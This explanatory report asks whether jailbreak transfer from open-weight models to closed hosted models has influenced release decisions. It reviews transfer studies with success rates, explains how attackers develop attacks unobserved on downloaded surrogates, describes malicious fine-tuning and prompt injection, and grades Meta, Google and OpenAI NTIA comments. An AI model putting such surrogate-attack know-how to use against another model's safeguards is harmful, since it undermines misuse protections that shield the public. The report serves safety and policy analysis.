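# Has jailbreak transfer to closed models ever shaped a decision to release an AI model?

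## What is jailbreak transfer, and how could it bear on a release decision?

Jailbreak transfer occurs when an attack developed on one language model also works on another. Some developers publish models that anyone can download and inspect, while others keep theirs on company servers and sell access. An attacker can develop a prompt on a downloaded model and then try it on a commercial chatbot whose inner workings outsiders can't see. In July 2023 researchers showed that this worked, to very different degrees, against the best-known chatbots of the time. A developer who publishes a model may therefore help people attack other models, possibly including its own, and could have reason to withhold, delay or alter the release.

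### Open models, closed models and surrogates

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed model, also called a hosted model, runs only on the servers of its developer or a partner. Users of closed models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 send text and receive text back, but can't see the computation in between.

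Developers train most models of both kinds to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Refusal training is one safeguard, or measure against misuse. Hosted models often have others, such as input and output filters or account monitoring. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the filters and monitoring. They can also remove its refusals through malicious fine-tuning, which is further training meant to remove a model's refusals or increase its harmful abilities. Modest extra training is enough to remove refusals, according to *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025).

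An attacker who wants harmful help from an open-weight model therefore has little need for a jailbreak. Transfer is attractive because closed models are usually more capable. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* puts the historical lag of open-weight models at six months or more. Researchers call an open-weight model a surrogate when an attacker uses it to develop an attack meant for a closed model.

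An attacker with access to a model's weights can compute how small changes to a prompt would shift the model's chance of complying, and can search methodically for a prompt that works. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, call techniques that need this access white-box, and techniques that only send queries and read the answers black-box. A private copy also helps with black-box techniques, because the attacker can test as many prompts as the hardware allows without a provider watching. On a hosted model, every attempt costs money and may draw attention. *Climbing the Hill* (2026), which describes training one model to attack others, reports that the query budget was too small to train against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

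### The study of July 2023

The concern goes back to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), by a team from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI. The paper described an automatic search for strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, make a model likely to comply. The team used two sizes of Vicuna, an open chatbot trained on ChatGPT's answers, as surrogates, and for one of the strings also used two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They looked for strings that worked on 25 harmful requests at once, then added them to 388 other requests and sent these to five hosted models.

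Share of 388 harmful requests that each hosted model answered, in percent, as Zou and colleagues measured it:

| Hosted model | Plain request | Best single short string | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

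Later writers tend to quote the last column, which allows the attacker several tries. A request counts as answered if any of three short strings, or a longer one that joined them, succeeded. PaLM 2 also gave eight answers to each prompt, and one harmful answer was enough. The paper's text has slightly different figures for the GPT models, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

Claude 2 answered about eight of the 388 requests. The team took this as a sign that newer models might be more resistant to such attacks, but had two reservations. Anthropic's chat interface seemed to screen requests before they reached the model, and adding manually written text to the prompt sometimes worked on Claude 2 where the strings alone had failed.

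The other reservation concerned the GPT models, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers and so was in some sense a distilled copy of it. In image recognition, attacks were already known to transfer well between a model and its distilled copies. Zou and colleagues suggested that this was why the attacks worked best on GPT-3.5. It can hardly be the whole explanation, since the attacks succeeded more often on PaLM 2 than on GPT-4, and about as often on Claude 1 as on GPT-4. For PaLM 2 and Claude 1, they offered the looser idea that language models trained on similar text may share weaknesses. They wrote that a proper test would be to make distilled copies of Claude or GPT-4 and see whether attacks on the copies transferred better.

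Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a version of that test on open-weight models. They compared 20 models using 10,329 attack prompts. To measure how alike two models were, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found each one's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's internal representation. Similarity is the share of neighbouring pairs found in either model that appear in both. Highly similar models never showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. The team then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. In all three cases tested, attacks built on the imitator worked better on the model it had imitated. In the clearest case, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. This supports the 2023 explanation, at least among open models, whose internals the experimenters could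 examine.

### How well transfer works on hosted models now

The attack strings of 2023 work much less often on newer models. Luo and Han reran the method with 15 tries at each of 100 harmful requests. It broke GPT-3.5 on 99% of them, GPT-4o on 15% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 2%. Plain requests, repeated as often, succeeded on 56%, 7% and 5%, so the attack did slightly worse against Claude than simply asking. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports similarly low success rates for strings built on Qwen3-8B, with 2.0% on OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A refined variant in *TAO-Attack* (2026) had a success rate of 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its rates on GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini stayed low.

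Other methods transfer much better. From the same Qwen surrogate, the new method in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* reached 64.0% on o4-mini and 71.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks in ordinary language also seem to transfer better than machine-made strings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found this for readable prompts developed on Vicuna, on every model tested except GPT-3.5. It suggests that these prompts exploit weaknesses in how models handle meaning, which models with similar training data share.

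The experiment most directly relevant to release decisions used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as its surrogate. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) took the 40 attacks that had worked best on that model, each a made-up conversation leading to a harmful request, and replayed them unchanged on hosted models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each gave seriously harmful answers to 70% of them and GPT-4o mini to 90%, compared with 17.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Forty is a small sample, and gpt-oss-120b also judged the answers. The rate on GPT-5 drops to 17.5% if only a complete guide that a novice could follow counts as success.

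Attacks developed on other models can still succeed against Claude, despite its lower figures. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model solely against Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. On AdvBench, the set of harmful requests from the 2023 study, its prompts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on 71% of requests within ten tries, compared with 98.8% on the Llama model itself. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built attacks on Qwen2.5-14B and found average success rates of 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The open-weight targets they listed alongside these had rates of 41% to 61%.

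Several teams have looked for transfer and found little or none. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), attack images built on a small Qwen model raised GPT-5's rate of harmful answers from 24% to 26% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 30% to 20%. The paper suggests that the cause is the difference in size between the Qwen model and the targets. Negative results are also common for prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that injections optimised on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5, although they worked well on new tasks with the models they were optimised on. A black-box search run directly against GPT-5 succeeded in about 5% of attempts.

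How well attacks transfer depends heavily on how well the surrogate itself resists attack. The clearest figures come from a public prompt-injection competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's open Qwen3 VL, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and the less thoroughly aligned Qwen. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also found it, with attacks transferring from gpt-oss-120b to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with 46% success and in the opposite direction with 6%. This is awkward for developers, because an open-weight model with good refusal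 training may make a better surrogate than one with poor refusal training.

Success rates from different teams can't be compared directly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applied three scoring procedures to the same eight attacks on the same three models, and got mean success rates of 68.3%, 20.0% and 26.8%. A good part of the gap comes from whether a judge looks for harmful content or only for the absence of a refusal. Rates also rise with the number of tries. With no attack at all, GPT-3.5 answered 46% of Luo and Han's harmful requests within five tries and 67% within 80. A success rate therefore means little unless we also know how often the model answers the plain request. The measurements still suggest that a small, freely available model is sometimes enough to find prompts that work on a leading hosted one, but success varies widely with the method, the surrogate and the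 company whose model is attacked.

### Three decisions that transfer could affect

A company that publishes a model's weights may be giving attackers a surrogate to use against other firms' models. Most of the harm would fall on those firms and the public, so the publisher would have to care about harm done through models it doesn't run. It would also have to consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Llama 3.1 8B has been available since 2024 and cannot be recalled, so one more model of that quality might add little. Some attacks need no surrogate. The best attack in Luo and Han's comparison, a fixed template, succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of those to Claude Sonnet 4 within 36 tries. A new surrogate would matter most if it were much stronger or better defended than earlier open models.

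A company that also sells a closed model puts its own product at risk when it releases an open sibling, meaning a model that shares research, data or training outputs with the closed one. Angell and colleagues found that similar models share weaknesses, which gives the company reason to worry that jailbreaks developed on the open model will transfer to the closed one. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) treats open models from the same developer as the more plausible surrogates, for example Qwen2-VL-7B for the hosted Qwen-VL-Max, and its chosen pairings did better than random ones.

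Attacks are not guaranteed to transfer between models from the same developer, however. The attacks from gpt-oss-120b worked as often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on OpenAI's own GPT-5. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) replayed attacks between four generations of Google's open models and found that they drew out harmful content only 1.4–7.9% of the time, compared with 12.3–33.7% on the generation they were developed against. The replayed attacks avoided a refusal far more often, in 14–52% of cases, and an earlier version of the paper had reported those higher rates as transfer. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, the attacker in *Climbing the Hill* that had trained on GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded against the more robust GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.9% of prompt injections on the first try and 7.3% within ten tries. Further training can build on a success rate this low. The same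 project started with a ten-try rate of 6.1% on Terra and raised it to 45.0% by training further against that model.

A company that launches a closed model faces a different problem, because the surrogates are already on other people's computers. It can run transferred attacks against the new model before launch and, if they work, retrain it, add filters or hold it back. Angell and colleagues favour filters that sit outside the model, because they think training alone leaves the shared weakness in place. The company can also release the model in stages, by size, by group of users or by form of access. It keeps control of the model after launch, so it can repair mistakes more easily than it could with open weights. Zou and colleagues expected some of their published attack strings to stop working once the companies knew of them, but doubted that anyone could fully remove the underlying weakness.

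### Grading what developers disclose

Developers explain their choices in public statements, comments to regulators and release documents (the model cards, system cards, technical reports and launch posts they publish with a model). What they disclose about transfer for each decision fits one of five categories.

| Grade | What the public record contains |
|---|---|
| Given as a reason for a decision | The developer states that transfer led it to withhold, delay or alter a release |
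| Tested before release but not decisive | The developer reports trying transferred attacks before launch and ties no change to the result |
| Acknowledged but not weighed | The developer notes that attacks can carry over, with no test and no stated bearing on the decision |
| Used as an argument for openness | The developer cites transfer in favour of publishing weights, for example because outsiders can then find flaws that closed models share |
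| Not mentioned | Nothing about transfer appears |

Only statements about attacks that transfer from one model to another count as evidence here. A developer who withholds weights for fear of malicious fine-tuning, or delays a chatbot because testers jailbroke it directly, has given a different reason. The grades are also based on stated reasons, and a company with several reasons may prefer to publish the one that makes it look best.

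The last grade needs the most care, because developers learn much of what they know about transfer in private. Zou and colleagues shared their preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, so all four must have known of the problem by mid-2023. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues gave their full set of attacks only to the affected providers. The organisers of the competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* gave the complete data to British and American government institutes, and gave participating labs the attacks on their own models. A company that discussed such material before a launch would have good reason not to say so, because naming the surrogate that works best against its product would give attackers a starting point.

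If a developer doesn't mention transfer, that is only weak evidence that it didn't consider it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer considered transfer in its release decision, and that developers who do so mention it publicly half the time. If a document omits it, the probability that the developer considered it falls from 50% to about 33% (0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5)). If only one in ten would mention it, the probability falls only to 47%. The omission is stronger evidence when the developer describes its other adversarial tests at length, because a company willing to publish those has less reason to leave this one out.

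## What have developers said about transfer, in public and to regulators?

Developers have had two obvious occasions to speak about transfer. The New York Times asked developers about it when Zou and colleagues published their study in July 2023. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic talked about strengthening their safeguards, and none connected the attacks with a decision about what to release. In early 2024, a US agency invited comments on open-weight models. Meta and Google cited the study in footnotes to passages that favoured open models, and OpenAI didn't mention transfer.

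### The press responses of July 2023

The companies had little notice. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times, on the day the study came out, that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their methods earlier that week. He didn't list Meta, although Zou and colleagues name it in their disclosure note. The ethics section of their paper may explain the difference, since it mentions only the organisations hosting the closed models they studied, and Meta's model was open.

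Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, nine days before the study appeared. The findings came too late to affect that decision unless Meta heard about them much earlier than the other developers did.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave Metz a statement. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's interim head of policy and societal impacts, said the company was researching ways to block attacks like these and had more work to do. Hannah Wong of OpenAI thanked the researchers for disclosing the attacks and said the company was consistently working to make its models more robust. Elijah Lawal of Google said that Bard, the company's chatbot at the time, already had important guardrails of the kind the research suggested, and that Google would keep improving them.

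All three companies were talking about safeguards. None mentioned open models or said that future launches would depend on how well a model resisted transferred attacks. These statements belong in the grade "acknowledged but not weighed", which is slightly generous because the companies acknowledged the attacks without commenting on where they came from.

These statements are weak evidence about release policy, though. The chatbots were already on the market, so a repair was the natural thing to promise. A reporter also chose the quotes, and the companies may have told him more than he printed. Some repairs seem to have followed quickly. The non-profit Center for AI Safety wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, published in August 2023, that the companies had taken preliminary measures against the attacks. Transferred attacks therefore seem to have changed the defences of products already in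 use, but this doesn't show that they affected a decision to release a model.

The question of release was much more pressing for Meta. Metz connected the study with Meta's recent decision to let anyone use its technology, and noted that some people in the industry had criticised that decision because powerful AI could spread with few controls. He reported that the company favoured openness in order to speed up progress in AI and understand the risks better. These reasons are general, and he quoted nobody from Meta on the study. Meta's grade for July 2023 is therefore "not mentioned".

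The strongest reaction came from Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked as a researcher at Google but was speaking as a security specialist, not for the company. He called the paper "a game changer" that could force the whole industry to rethink how it builds guardrails, and thought that more discoveries like it might lead to legislation. But he too was concerned with guardrails, not with whether companies should publish weights.

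In the same week, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and included adversarial robustness in its list of research areas. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also testified before the US Senate that week. According to the Center for AI Safety's account of his testimony, he feared that bad actors could repurpose open-source models once these became powerful enough. His concern was misuse of the open models themselves, and neither his testimony nor the Forum's announcement connected open models with adversarial attacks.

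### The authors and their partners disagreed about openness

People connected with the study drew different conclusions about what it meant for open release. Fortune (2023) asked Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-wrote it, whether their work meant that companies should stop open-sourcing powerful models. They said absolutely not, because they would never have found the vulnerability without open models to experiment on. Fredrikson thought it much better to have many people looking for solutions than a few people holding "zero day exploits", meaning attacks that the defenders don't know about.

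The Center for AI Safety, where two other authors worked, drew nearly the opposite lesson. It called the attack "another risk enabled by Meta's open source model" and wrote that "one open source model can jeopardize the security of many other AI systems". A developer would need to make this argument to cite transfer as a reason for withholding a model, and an outside group had made it publicly, against Meta, within days of the study.

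The newsletter wrongly named Llama 2 as a model that the researchers had studied to create the attacks. The strings that worked on the commercial chatbots came from Vicuna and Guanaco, which other groups had built from Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta had intended that model only for researchers, but it leaked. Llama 2 was one of the targets. The study therefore shows that an open model can help people attack closed ones, but not that releasing Llama 2 gave attackers anything new.

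The Center also did not ask Meta to withhold its models. It recommended more research on defences, and suggested that governments and companies keep AI out of some critical areas until the defences work. In the paper, Zou and colleagues judged that publishing their method would do little extra harm for the time being, because many handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating, but they expected the danger to grow as AI systems began to act on their own. They left open whether such attacks should limit the uses of language models, and did not discuss whether the attacks should limit the publication of weights.

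### The US consultation of March 2024

Developers had a much better opportunity to discuss the subject eight months later, in February 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a long list of questions about powerful models with widely available weights. President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department in October 2023 to consult the public about these models, and the NTIA ran the consultation for the department.

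Commenters could raise transfer in answer to several of NTIA's questions. The agency asked how the risks of public weights compare with those of non-public weights, and whether state or non-state actors could use public weights in novel ways to create or worsen security risks. It also asked how open weights might make AI safer, and anyone who shared Kolter and Fredrikson's view could say so there. In July 2024 the agency recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being.

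These comments are advocacy. A company that publishes weights has a reason to play down the dangers, while one that sells only hosted models has a reason to play them up. But companies also tend to make their best arguments in these comments, with far more space than a press statement allows. The comments show which risks each company was willing to discuss in public, but not everything it considered.

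### Meta: a footnote about fallible safeguards

In a comment to NTIA, Meta argued that the government should keep restrictions on open models to a minimum. It asked NTIA to judge these models by their marginal risk. Meta compared them with older technology, giving the example of phishing emails, which criminals have long written without AI, and with closed models.

In the second comparison, Meta wrote that a closed approach "is not necessarily safer" because attackers can steal a closed model's weights, the safeguards on a hosted model are fallible, companies can release models by accident, and insiders can be a threat. A footnote to that sentence cites the study by Zou and colleagues. Meta added that the security benefits of openness generally make open models safer.

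The study is relevant only to the second of the four reasons. It supports that reason well, but Meta didn't mention that the researchers had developed the attacks using open models. The experiment shows the safeguards of closed models failing, and it also shows that open models can help people defeat those safeguards.

This omission exposes a gap in Meta's second comparison, which sets the harm people do with a newly opened model against the harm they do with a closed one. Even if both are measured carefully, the comparison misses how much the harm done with the closed model increases once attackers can practise on the open one. The marginal risk of the release is that increase plus the harm done with the newly opened model, minus whatever harm would have occurred anyway with the help of existing open models.

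Meta's conclusion might still have been right, for a reason Meta didn't give. By 2024 attackers could use other surrogates or jailbreak hosted models directly, so *t* may have been close to zero for any one release.

Other parts of the comment come close to discussing transfer. In answer to NTIA's question about novel security risks, Meta said that malicious actors would probably use both open weights and closed models, but it didn't consider that they might use the open weights to attack the closed models. Later it wrote that studying a model's weights can reveal whether the model is vulnerable to adversarial attacks. It added that testers who want to imitate a determined state attacker need the weights, since such an attacker is likely to have them. The case for worrying about transfer also starts from the point that weights help people find vulnerabilities, but Meta applied that point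 only to vulnerabilities in the model whose weights are available.

The company also said that bad actors who find a flaw in a hosted model are unlikely to report it, so the provider has to find it alone. Surrogates make this worse because the provider never sees the attackers' trial and error on a private copy.

Weaknesses shared by open and closed models appear again as a point in favour of openness in Meta's section on security benefits. Meta cited *ArtPrompt*, a paper on jailbreaks that use pictures made of typed characters. Meta said the paper had found vulnerabilities in both closed and open models, including Llama 2, and said it was taking note of the findings for its future benchmarks.

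Meta also described its safety testing at some length. More than 350 people had tried to get unsafe responses from Llama 2, using methods that included hypothetical questions, misspelled inputs and long conversations. At the DEF CON hacking convention in 2023, over 2,500 people tested it alongside models from several other companies. Meta reported no test of whether attacks found on Llama 2 also worked on other companies' models. Given how much it disclosed about its other tests, the omission suggests that transfer wasn't part of the testing programme, although Meta could have tested for it and kept the results private.

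In the closing pages, on national interest and regulation, Meta warned that restrictions would hand leadership in AI to other countries. It also said that the computing power used to train a model is a poor measure of its risk, and that the First Amendment may protect the publication of some software. Elsewhere it acknowledged that some models should stay closed and that it had withheld a few, but it did not connect this to transfer.

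The best grade for the comment is "used as an argument for openness". Meta cited the study by Zou and colleagues against the safeguards of hosted models, and everything the study found about those safeguards came from transferred attacks, so Meta was relying on transfer. A stricter reader could choose "not mentioned", because Meta never used the word "transfer" or described the idea.

### Google: six risks, none of them transfer

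Google had more at stake than Meta in one respect, because any attack that transferred from its open-weight Gemma models to its closed Gemini models would have harmed its own product. It told NTIA that it was one of only a handful of companies that had released both state-of-the-art closed models and open-weight ones. Google also knew the research well, since one of its models was a target and two of its researchers were co-authors.

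Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) lists the study among the benefits of open models. It says researchers had used these models to advance safety research, including work on adversarial attacks, and cites Zou and colleagues as the example. Kolter and Fredrikson had told Fortune essentially the same thing. Google didn't mention that the study's attacks had succeeded against closed models, including one of its own.

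Google then listed six ways in which publishing a model's weights makes it riskier than keeping them private:

1. The developer can't withdraw the weights once people have copied them.
2. Bad actors can fine-tune the model for malicious purposes.
3. Someone can tamper with an open project, and flaws in an open model can spread to models that others build from it.
4. The developer can't apply central protections, such as filters on what the model produces.
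5. Abilities may come to light only after wide release, when it is too late to reconsider.
6. Many separate uses can add up to a larger risk for society, for example when people link several open models together.

The list doesn't include attacks on closed models, but its third and sixth points come close. In the third, Google recognised that a weakness can pass from one model to its descendants, and contrasted this with closed models, whose providers can find and patch known flaws more easily. The similarity that lets descendants inherit a flaw could also let an attack on one model work on a related model. In the sixth, Google recognised that models can be more dangerous in combination than alone, but its example involved only open models, and it didn't consider what an open model and a hosted one might make possible together.

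In a footnote to the second point, Google did note that malicious use isn't unique to open models, because bad actors can jailbreak closed ones too, but it added that open weights make malicious modification more likely. Like Meta, Google cited the weakness of closed models to put the risks of open ones in context, though it drew its conclusions more carefully.

Google told NTIA that considering a model in isolation isn't enough, and recommended looking at the environment in which the model will operate. This advice would cover transfer if applied that way, since other companies' chatbots are clearly part of that environment. But Google's examples were the strength of outside cybersecurity and the availability of information about weapons in books and on the web.

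One of Google's practical proposals could make transfer easier. Google suggested that developers of the most capable models first offer them through a hosted service for an extended period, and publish the weights only if there are no major safety incidents. This would give developers time to see how people misuse the models. But if a developer kept the hosted version running after publishing the weights, attackers could practise on an exact copy of their target, which is a better surrogate than any related model. Google didn't discuss how a developer in that position should protect its hosted service.

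In the comment's section on business risks, Google wrote that publishing a model can leak intellectual property, lead to misuse that the company can't control, and damage its reputation. Google didn't mention a loss of security for its closed products, although it sells them.

Google's silence on transfer is more informative than Meta's because Google volunteered six reasons for caution, so it was not simply avoiding the subject of risk. It probably either considered transfer unimportant or preferred not to draw attention to it. Like Meta, Google cited a study of transfer without naming transfer itself, and it receives the same grade, "used as an argument for openness".

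### OpenAI: what an attacker can do with the weights

OpenAI had the most obvious reason to complain about transfer. Its two models were among those that the 2023 attacks had beaten most often overall, and in March 2024 its main business was hosted models. It had published the weights of some other systems, such as the speech recogniser Whisper, but no large language model since GPT-2 in 2019, so it had little to lose as a publisher by arguing that other companies' open models were weakening its safeguards. OpenAI (2024) didn't make that argument or mention the study.

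OpenAI named two special considerations for assessing models before publishing their weights. The first was that malicious users can fine-tune an open model to make it more harmful, so developers should test a reasonable range of modified versions. The second was that users who hold the weights can often remove system-level safeguards. Both considerations are about harm that someone does with the open model itself.

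To support its case for hosted access, OpenAI wrote that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It said it could not have stopped those groups if they had been able to run the models on their own hardware. The example compares attackers who use a hosted model, where the provider can monitor them, with attackers who use an open model unobserved. Transfer combines the two, because attackers develop a jailbreak unobserved and use OpenAI's servers only once they have one that works.

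The comment also describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a procedure for assessing dangerous abilities, under which the company rated each model's risk in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. It would not deploy a model rated "High" or "Critical" unless safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium". These ratings cover what a model itself can do. A small open model with no dangerous knowledge would rate "Low" in every area but might still be useful for developing jailbreaks against a model that has such knowledge.

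OpenAI's proposal for other developers has the same limitation. OpenAI wanted safety assessments for models that require very large resources to create, on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. It thought that cheaper models posed a low risk of catastrophe and that the cost of assessing them could discourage innovation. This is reasonable if the danger comes from a model's own abilities. But the proposal would have exempted the surrogates that Zou and colleagues used for their main attack, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and were made by fine-tuning existing models at modest cost.

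In its comment, OpenAI compared releasing a dangerous model to disclosing a software flaw, which security researchers keep private until the people affected have had time to prepare. It suggested that a developer might warn the operators of critical infrastructure before a wide release, or let them use the model early to improve their defences. OpenAI did not suggest doing the same for other AI developers, but a company worried about transfer could easily adapt the idea by giving them the weights some weeks in advance, so that they could test their hosted models against attacks built on the new model.

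The grade is "not mentioned". OpenAI's comment is much shorter than Meta's and focuses on catastrophic risks, so the omission is weaker evidence than it would be in a full list of dangers. It still shows that OpenAI didn't consider transfer one of the main arguments about open weights at the time, or at least didn't want to present it as one.

### The three comments compared

The three companies largely agreed about the familiar dangers of open weights, and differed more in how seriously they took them.

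| Risk of publishing weights | Meta | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can't take the weights back | Discussed | Discussed | Discussed |
| Malicious fine-tuning or other modification | Discussed | Discussed | Discussed |
| No central filters or monitoring | Discussed, with doubts about how well these work on closed models | Discussed | Discussed |
| Flaws spread to models built from the open one | Not discussed | Discussed | Not discussed |
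| Attacks carry over to closed models | Study cited for another point | Study cited for another point | Not discussed |
| **Grade for transfer** | Used as an argument for openness | Used as an argument for openness | Not mentioned |

These grades apply only to three companies in the spring of 2024. Hugging Face (2024), which runs the most widely used platform for sharing open models, also sent NTIA a comment, and other developers may have raised transfer there or elsewhere. The grades don't cover Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM, Stability AI or EleutherAI. They also don't cover what any developer told governments in 2025 and 2026, in consultations such as those on the US AI Action Plan, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and the American framework for testing models before release. By then developers had much more evidence about transfer than in March 2024, so their views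 could have changed considerably.

Groups that don't develop models also commented. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) called for better forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive, and for measures to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, examined how far open models trail the leading closed ones, and expected that rising costs and greater secrecy might widen the gap. If it does widen, attackers will have more to gain from jailbreaking a closed model, and so more use for a surrogate. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 newsletter remains the clearest statement from a non-developer that transfer is a drawback of publishing weights.

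### Does the study support the case for openness?

Google and Meta used the same paper for different purposes, and Google's use of it is easier to defend. Zou and colleagues' method requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders could not have developed it on closed models alone. Without open models, the companies would have had to find the problem themselves or learn of it from an attacker. Finding a vulnerability is also especially useful when the model is hosted, because the provider can fix it for every user at once.

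Publishing weights helps security on balance only if developers repair flaws faster than attackers can find and use new ones. Attackers read the same papers and download the same models as defenders. Newer models resist the 2023 attack strings well, but other methods still transfer, so developers haven't removed the underlying weakness so far.

Meta's argument is weaker. The study shows that the safeguards of closed models can fail, but the attacks that defeated them were built on open models. To show that closed models are no safer, Meta needed jailbreaks that work without a surrogate model. Many exist, including the *ArtPrompt* attack, which Meta cited ten pages later.

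Both companies also wrote about open models in general, but a release decision concerns a particular model. Researchers and attackers both gain little from another open model of familiar quality, and more from one that is stronger or better defended. If a developer justifies a specific release by the attacks outsiders will discover with the model, it should expect attackers to discover some of them too. It therefore has a reason to find out which hosted models such attacks work on before it publishes the weights.

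## Did Google weigh the risk that Gemma would help attackers against Gemini?

Google has a particular reason to weigh this risk, because it builds its open-weight Gemma models from the research behind its closed Gemini models, so the two families may share weaknesses. Fortune raised the risk on the day Google launched the first Gemma, in February 2024. Google has since published technical reports on four generations of Gemma, which cover several dangers of publishing weights but not the risk to Gemini.

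### What the two families share

Google DeepMind wrote in the first technical report, *Gemma* (2024), that the models had benefited from the Gemini programme's code, data, architecture, instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and evaluations. Later generations kept these links and in some ways strengthened them. Two of the closest are the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads, and distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce the predictions of a teacher model, which is usually larger.

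| Generation | Tokenizer | Learning from a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2024), 2 and 7 billion parameters | A subset of Gemini's | A larger model compared candidate answers, which helped Google choose the training data |
| Gemma 2 (2024), 2 to 27 billion | Gemini's | Distillation for the two smaller models, and fine-tuning mostly on a larger model's answers |
| Gemma 3 (2025), 1 to 27 billion | Gemini 2.0's | Distillation for every size |
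| Gemma 4 (2026), 2 to 31 billion | Gemini 2.5's | No mention of a teacher |

Google hasn't said which models served as teachers. *Gemma 2* (2024) mentions its "target distillation from 27B to 9B" when describing a small experiment, so the 9-billion-parameter model may have learned from another Gemma. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that even the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had a teacher. Google had published no larger Gemma, so a Gemini model is the obvious candidate.

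This matters because Zou and colleagues thought their attacks worked well on GPT-3.5 partly because Vicuna, their surrogate, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Vicuna was trained only on the finished text, while Gemma 3 was trained on a sample of 256 possible next pieces of text at each step, along with the probabilities its teacher model assigned to them, which provide much more information. If the teacher was a Gemini model, Google has published something close to a distilled copy of that model.

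The link is harder to judge for Gemma 4. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google describes both main stages of training as similar to Gemma 3's but doesn't mention distillation. In its *Gemma 4* launch announcement, Google says the models come from the same research and technology as Gemini 3. Google DeepMind lists a later model that combines Gemma 4 with research from Gemini Diffusion, so the two families have continued to share research.

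### Why shared origins might help an attacker, and why they might not

*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) suggests that attacks often fail to transfer because models represent harmfulness differently, perhaps because of differences in architecture, training data and training methods. Gemma and Gemini have a good deal of all three in common, which is one reason to expect more transfer between them. Google also trains both to follow the same safety policies, so they may have learned to refuse the same requests and be vulnerable to the same attacks. The shared tokenizer could help machine-generated attack strings in particular to transfer, since both models would process such a string as much the same sequence of tokens.

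However, the paper's own results show that belonging to the same model family isn't enough for an attack to transfer. Attack strings built on Llama 2 7B scored 0 against the larger Llama 2 13B and 2 against Llama 3 8B, but 30 against GPT-3.5. A well-defended model can evidently resist attacks built on a model from its own family better than a less defended model from another family can.

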